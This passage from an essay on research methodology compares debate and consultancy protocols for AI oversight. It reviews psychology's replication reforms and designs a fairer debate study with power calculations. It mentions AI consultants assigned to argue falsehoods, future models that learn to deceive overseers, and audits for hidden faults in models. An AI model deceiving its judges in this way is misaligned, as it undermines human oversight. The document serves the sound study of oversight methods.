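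The COVID-19 study shows how much depends on the 50% rule. From its published results, judges were right in about 84% of sessions with a truthful consultant and 37% of sessions with an untruthful one. If consultants told the truth in a share q of sessions, and judges behaved as before, accuracy would be

37 + (84 − 37) × q

If consultants are honest in half of sessions (q = 0.5), judges in consultancy would be right about 60% of the time, ten points below debate's 70%. Consultancy would match debate at q = 0.7 and reach about 79% at q = 0.9. In Michael and colleagues' study, dishonest human consultants fooled judges 40% of the time, which implies that judges were right about 88% of the time with honest ones. Consultancy would then match debate's 84% if consultants were honest in about 86% of sessions. These figures are rough because judges who knew that consultants were usually honest would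 trust them more, whether they were right or wrong.

Critics of the 50% rule often prefer open consultancy, in which the AI chooses which answer to defend. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) uses it because forcing a consultant to defend an answer it would reject can make consultancy artificially weak. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reported no known published test in which any protocol had helped human judges more than open consultancy with a leading AI model. The paper's own two attempts to improve on open consultancy failed.

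Michael and colleagues chose the 50% rule so that consultancy would represent the worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings train a model. If the raters can't tell true answers from false ones, training rewards the model for sounding right, and in the worst case the model argues for falsehoods as skilfully as it can. The rule also makes both answers equally likely at the start, as in debate. To keep the comparison even, the team also gave the lone consultant twice as much space per round as each debater.

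Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues consider the usual baseline weak, but they also explain why open consultancy cannot simply replace it. If the AI picks an answer and the judge always believes it, a model that is right 90% of the time scores 90%. This may beat every form of debate, yet the protocol provides no oversight. A result that depends on the honesty of today's models may be a poor guide to a future model that has learned to deceive.

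They suggest measuring how much better an AI does by telling the truth:

advantage of truth = ln(p_true) − ln(p_false)

Here p_true is the probability the judge gives the AI's answer when the AI argues for the truth, and p_false is the probability the judge gives it when the AI argues for a falsehood. If a judge gives a truthful AI's answer 0.8 and a lying AI's answer 0.6, the advantage is 0.29. The measure doesn't depend on how often the AI chooses to lie.

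The COVID-19 study allows a rough version of this calculation, using the share of judges persuaded in place of their probabilities. In consultancy, truthful consultants persuaded 84% of judges and untruthful ones 63%, an advantage of 0.29. In debate, the true side persuaded 70% and the false side 30%, an advantage of 0.85. Debate therefore gave the AI a much stronger reason to be truthful, even though a consultant that was honest 90% of the time would have led more judges to the right answer.

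The fair baseline therefore depends on the claim. Assigning consultants a side lets researchers see how judges respond to a lying consultant, which they need to know to argue that debate rewards honesty. Arguing that people should use debate instead of consulting a mostly truthful AI requires a comparison with open consultancy, and none of the human studies here shows that debate does better.

Neither baseline separates the benefit of hearing both answers defended from the benefit of letting the two sides attack each other. Double consultancy does, because the judge hears two consultants who argue for opposite answers and never reply to one another. In a related comparison with AI judges, Elasky and colleagues found that debate beat open consultancy with three of five pairs of models, but that removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference. One independent critique provided most of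 the benefit. If human judges respond the same way, much of debate's advantage over an ordinary consultant comes from having a second opinion.

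## Which of psychology's reforms would help, and at what cost

Only two of the 15 human experiments in the two sets of coding tables had a confirmed preregistration. The apparent success of debate also depends heavily on a disputed baseline. Psychologists have been trying reforms for problems like these since the early 2010s. The reforms differ in which biases they prevent, how well they work and how much they cost.

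### What happened when researchers repeated published studies

The main reason for the reforms was disappointing replications, which test an earlier claim with new data. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a large group of psychologists, reported that fewer than half of the 100 published studies it had repeated gave the original result. *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and O'Donnell, 2018) reported replications of 28 psychological findings with 15,305 people. Fifteen findings (54%) were replicated, and the median effect fell from 0.60 standard deviations in the original studies to 0.15 in the replications.

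In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) covered a wider range of subjects, including economics, education and political science. They tested 274 claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. The replications supported 55% of the claims, or 49% when each paper counts equally. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications.

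Small samples explain few of these failures, because the typical replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original. But a failed replication doesn't prove that the original researchers did anything wrong. The team chose only positive results to repeat, so some of those results were bound to be lucky overestimates, and a replication can differ from the original in ways that matter. The success rate also depends on the definition of success, and ranged from 29% to 75% across thirteen definitions.

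A successful replication doesn't prove that a result is unbiased. If a second laboratory repeated the ClearPath study with the same screens, headed "ClearPath" and "Baseline", it would probably reproduce the label effect too.

### Preregistration

Preregistration makes it harder for researchers to choose an outcome, an exclusion rule or a statistical model after seeing which one helps them. These choices can greatly affect a study's results. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* cites a project in which independent analysts reanalysed the data from published studies. The analysts reached the same broad conclusion 74% of the time, but closely matched the original estimate only 34% of the time.

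Preregistration doesn't correct biasing labels, unblinded raters or a badly tuned baseline, so the inventor of ClearPath could preregister an unfair comparison and follow her plan exactly.

Many plans are also too vague to restrict researchers, and many researchers depart from them. *The potential of preregistration in psychology* (van den Akker, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) compared the plans for 300 psychology studies with the published papers. The plans often lacked methodological details, and researchers frequently departed from them without disclosing it. An earlier check of 27 preregistered studies, *Comparing dream to reality*, found departures in 25, and only one study disclosed them all. Departing from a plan that turns out to be flawed can be good judgment, but readers need to know about it.

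Reviewers seldom check a paper against its preregistration. *The Uptake of Preregistration*, a study of sports science, cites an analysis of 201 preregistered articles in the PLOS journals. Only 18% of reviewers or editors mentioned the preregistration, and 10% discussed how it related to the final paper.

Comparisons of preregistered and ordinary psychology studies conflict on whether preregistration lowers the share of positive results. They more consistently show that researchers who preregister are more likely to justify their sample sizes. Even this difference may not be caused by preregistration, since careful researchers may be more likely to preregister.

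Still, preregistration takes little effort, and AI researchers can do it. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes a set of trials on people's relationships with AI, approved by the UK AI Security Institute. The researchers preregistered every study and noted where their analyses departed from the plans. A useful plan for a safety study would name the model version, the main outcome, the exclusion rules, the number of judgments and the exact statistical test. Someone outside the team should then compare the plan with the paper.

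### Registered reports

In a registered report, a journal reviews the plan and decides whether to publish before anyone knows the results. The inventor of ClearPath would therefore have no reason to hide a disappointing result. Reviewers could also object to her baseline while she could still change it, although they might not notice the problem.

*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports with 152 ordinary psychology papers. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers but in 44% of the registered reports.

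Selective publication alone would have to be extreme to produce this gap. Suppose 44% of all studies have positive results, and researchers publish every one of them. For positive results to make up 96% of published papers, researchers could publish only about 3% of their negative results:

44 / (44 + 0.033 × 56) ≈ 0.96

Flexible analysis probably explains part of the gap. Researchers may also choose registered reports for hypotheses they doubt, in which case part of the gap is not evidence of bias.

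The main drawback is the months spent waiting for reviewers, which is a serious problem if the AI model under study may become unavailable in the meantime. Tyner and colleagues used a faster alternative, arranging peer review of each replication plan themselves before the work began. A safety team could ask two or three outsiders to review its plan within a couple of weeks. It would get early criticism of the baseline and tasks, but no promise of publication, so disappointing results could still go unpublished.

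### Repeating a study in several laboratories

When several laboratories run the same study, the result depends less on one researcher's manner or one group of participants. Many Labs 2 recruited 125 groups of participants from 36 countries and territories and gave each of its 28 tests to about half of the groups. The results varied much more from test to test than from place to place.

Many Labs 2 also tested two possible causes of bias, and found that task order and setting (online or in a laboratory) each explained very little of the variation in results. This is reassuring about long sessions of unrelated tasks, but less relevant when carry-over between methods is likely or when a method's inventor sits beside the participants.

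Running a study in more laboratories doesn't fix a flaw in the instructions they all use. It is also expensive, because each laboratory needs staff, ethics approval and participants. Debate researchers can reduce the cost by saving their transcripts, since another team can then show the same arguments to new judges without running the debates again. Auditing studies can't reduce the cost this way, because each new audit takes skilled people several days.

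### Adversarial collaboration

None of these reforms deals directly with researcher allegiance. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a study together and agree beforehand on what each result would mean. A supporter of debate would then have to accept a version of consultancy that a critic considers fair.

The best-known recent example tested two theories of consciousness. Integrated information theory places consciousness mainly in a network at the back of the brain, while global neuronal workspace theory emphasises the front, which it says helps broadcast information widely. Supporters of both theories and a group of neutral researchers preregistered the predictions and the criteria for passing or failing (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025, *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*). Neutral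 teams then recorded the brain activity of 256 people as they looked at images, and analysed the results. The teams used a third of the data to settle the analysis and the rest for the final test.

Both theories did badly on important predictions. The workspace theory predicted a burst of activity at the front of the brain when an image disappeared, but this was mostly absent. Integrated information theory predicted lasting synchrony within the back of the brain, but the researchers didn't find it. A study run by either side alone might well have focused on the failures of the other's theory.

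The collaboration didn't end the dispute. According to *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, the group declined to give a verdict, and supporters of the workspace theory published their own interpretation of the data. In *Adversarial Collaboration*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman recalls a similar experience decades earlier, when he accepted a colleague's critical test and then rejected the result because it went against him. The two took another eight years to publish their experiments, and neither changed their mind.

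Readers can use a comparison that both sides accepted before they knew the result, even though the opponents may not change their minds. The binge-eating trial, run jointly by investigators with different allegiances, suggests that such cooperation can work.

There is little systematic evidence on adversarial collaboration itself. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) notes that such projects are rare and that almost nothing is known about how participants judge them. The method has been used in AI safety, but not yet to study the techniques discussed here. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* announces a Forecasting Research Institute report on a project in which people who disagreed about AI risk worked on forecasts.

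### Guidelines for trials in AI evaluation

*Principles and Guidelines* (May 2026) adapts many of these reforms to AI. Its 33 guidelines cover uplift studies, which randomly assign people to work with or without AI to measure how much it helps. Most of the guidelines also suit tests of explanations or debate.

Researchers should report blinding separately for participants, administrators, assessors and analysts, and recruit graders who have no other role in the study. They should preregister a single main outcome and disclose non-financial conflicts of interest, which could include having invented the method. They should also say who had the final decision on the design, the analysis and publication.

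For new causal claims, *Principles and Guidelines* recommends a threshold of p < 0.005, stricter than the usual 0.05, but it mentions order effects only in a list of things to check during the analysis. That is reasonable for trials in which each person works under one condition, but an interpretability study in which everyone uses both methods needs to counterbalance their order from the start.

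The document acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether following its guidelines improves research. It also warns against adopting only some of them, because strength in one area can't make up for a gap in another. That is true of a study's overall credibility, but a small team that can't follow all 33 guidelines would still do well to randomise the order and blind its raters.

### Studying models that keep changing

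Trials of AI also have problems that psychology's reforms don't address. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews in which 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies described their difficulties. Only one worked at an AI company, so the interviews provide little evidence about how the companies run their own studies.

The model can change during the study. An interviewee noticed that the same model had begun to refuse more requests, and the earlier version was no longer available. If everyone gets the new version at once, the comparison can remain fair, but it measures the effect of a changing system. If one group mostly uses the old version and the other the new one, as would happen if a team ran its debates in spring and its consultancies in summer, the update can look like an effect of the method.

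Interviewees suggested that AI companies guarantee access to a fixed version of a model for as long as a study lasts. Safety researchers can often avoid the problem by using a model whose weights they can download and keep, or by preparing all the debates before recruiting any judges.

The interviewees also said it is often impossible to hide from participants whether they are using AI, so expectation effects remain even with blind assessors and analysts. Paskov and colleagues point out that researchers may not always want to remove these effects. If future overseers will know they are watching a debate, their confidence in debate will affect how well it works in practice.

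Another problem is that people in the control group may secretly use AI. A debate judge working at home could paste the question into a chatbot. Asking about an unpublished story that the judge can't see would largely prevent this.

Finally, a human study is expensive to repeat. When reviewers ask for results with a newer model, researchers have to recruit new participants rather than just rerun a program. By the time they finish, people may also have become better at using AI, which would make the old and new results hard to compare.

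### A fairer test of debate

Suppose a team wants to test debate against consultancy again, and expects judges to be right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, as they were in Michael and colleagues' study. It writes 148 two-answer questions about unpublished stories. A fixed version of an AI model then produces four sessions for each question:

| Protocol | First version | Second version |
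|---|---|---|
| Debate | The correct side speaks first | The correct side speaks last |
| Consultancy | The consultant defends the correct answer | The consultant defends the wrong answer |

This balances the sides exactly and uses every question equally often in both protocols, so easy questions can't favour debate. The team recruits 148 judges online, none of them authors or colleagues. A computer randomly assigns 74 to each protocol and gives each judge four sessions on different questions.

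The judges can see whether there are one or two speakers, but the screens use the word "discussion" for both protocols and label the speakers "Speaker 1" and "Speaker 2". The invitation describes the study only as being about how people judge arguments. Each judge sees only one protocol, so nothing in the study shows them that there is another.

A sceptic of debate designs the consultancy. She decides how long the consultant's arguments are and how to instruct the model, and she has as much time to improve these as debate's supporters have to improve their side. If she wants to let judges question the consultant, the team can't prepare those sessions in advance and needs a model that won't change during the study. Before the first session, she and the supporters preregister the analysis and sign a statement of which results would count for and against debate.

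During the analysis, a colleague disguises the names of the protocols until the team has decided which judges to exclude. To check the blinding, the team asks judges after their last verdict which result they think the researchers hoped for. If most judges in each group think the researchers hoped their group's format would do well, that belief is unlikely to explain a difference between the groups.

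### How many judgments the test needs

The usual target is an 80% chance of detecting the expected difference with a two-sided test at the 5% level. If all judgments are independent, the number needed for each protocol is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.84 × 0.16 + 0.74 × 0.26) / (0.84 − 0.74)² ≈ 257

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the first 0.84 from the 80% power. That 0.84 equals debate's expected accuracy only by coincidence. The two products measure how much individual verdicts vary, and the last bracket is the expected gap.

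The test therefore needs 514 independent judgments in total, or 257 per protocol. A correlation of 0.05 between verdicts by the same judge raises the number by a factor of 1 + 3 × 0.05 = 1.15, to 296 per protocol, so the design has 74 judges with four sessions each.

Michael and colleagues had 154 debates and 96 consultancies. Even if all their judgments were independent, a study of that size would detect a true gap of ten points only about 46% of the time. The median study discussed by Paskov and colleagues' interviewees had 110 participants. A study that split that many people evenly between two protocols and collected one judgment from each person would detect the same gap about a quarter of the time.

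The stricter threshold in *Principles and Guidelines* would raise the number of independent judgments from 257 to about 435 per protocol. When researchers can't estimate the effect from earlier work, it suggests planning for one of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. A gap between 84% and 74% is only about 0.25 standard deviations, so a debate study planned for the larger effect would be too small.

The gap may also be smaller than ten points, since replications often find smaller effects and the sceptic may choose a stronger baseline. If her consultancy raised judges' accuracy to 79%, the gap would be only five points, and the test would need about 940 independent judgments per protocol.

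### What the controls cost

Paying judges for the 592 sessions would cost only about £2,400 plus the recruitment site's fees, if each session takes 20 minutes and judges earn £12 an hour. Planning for a five-point gap, again with four sessions per judge, would raise this to about £8,600. The table gives rough estimates for the separate controls.

| Control | What it prevents or reveals | Extra cost |
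|---|---|---|
| Balanced sides and speaking order | Position and order effects | A few lines of code |
| Neutral names | Label effects | An hour of editing |
| Disguised names in the analysis | Exclusions that favour one protocol | A few hours of a colleague's time |
| Question about the researchers' hopes | Failed blinding | A minute per judge |
| Preregistration | Unnoticed changes to the plan | A day or two |
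| Outside judges | Authors' influence on verdicts | About £2,400 |
| Baseline chosen by a sceptic | An unfairly weak rival | Weeks of work, and perhaps a larger sample |
| Second laboratory | Peculiarities of one team | Roughly the cost of the judges again, plus staff |

The first five reforms take almost no time or money, and a team has little excuse for leaving them out. Including the sceptic takes the most time, but it is the only reform on the list meant to strengthen the baseline.

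Using people to argue, as Michael and colleagues did, would cost far more than any of these controls. With two debaters in each of the 296 debates and one consultant in each of the 296 consultancies, the study would need 888 extra person-sessions. At two hours each and £20 an hour, these would cost about £35,500.

Auditing studies are harder to run at an adequate size. If a tool raised the share of teams that find a hidden fault from 25% to 75%, a huge effect, the same formula would give 12 teams per group, or 24 in all, whereas Marks and colleagues' audit had four. The formula also underestimates the number needed when groups are this small.

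*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) concludes, after trial runs with volunteers, that uplift studies shouldn't aim for statistical power. It recommends describing how AI changes what people do instead of testing whether it helps. This makes sense for an audit with four teams, where a record of which clue led each team to the fault may be more informative than a success rate. But a description can't establish that a tool works better than no tool. It also leaves the researchers a lot of freedom to decide what was important, so someone with no stake in the tool should read the records and write the account.
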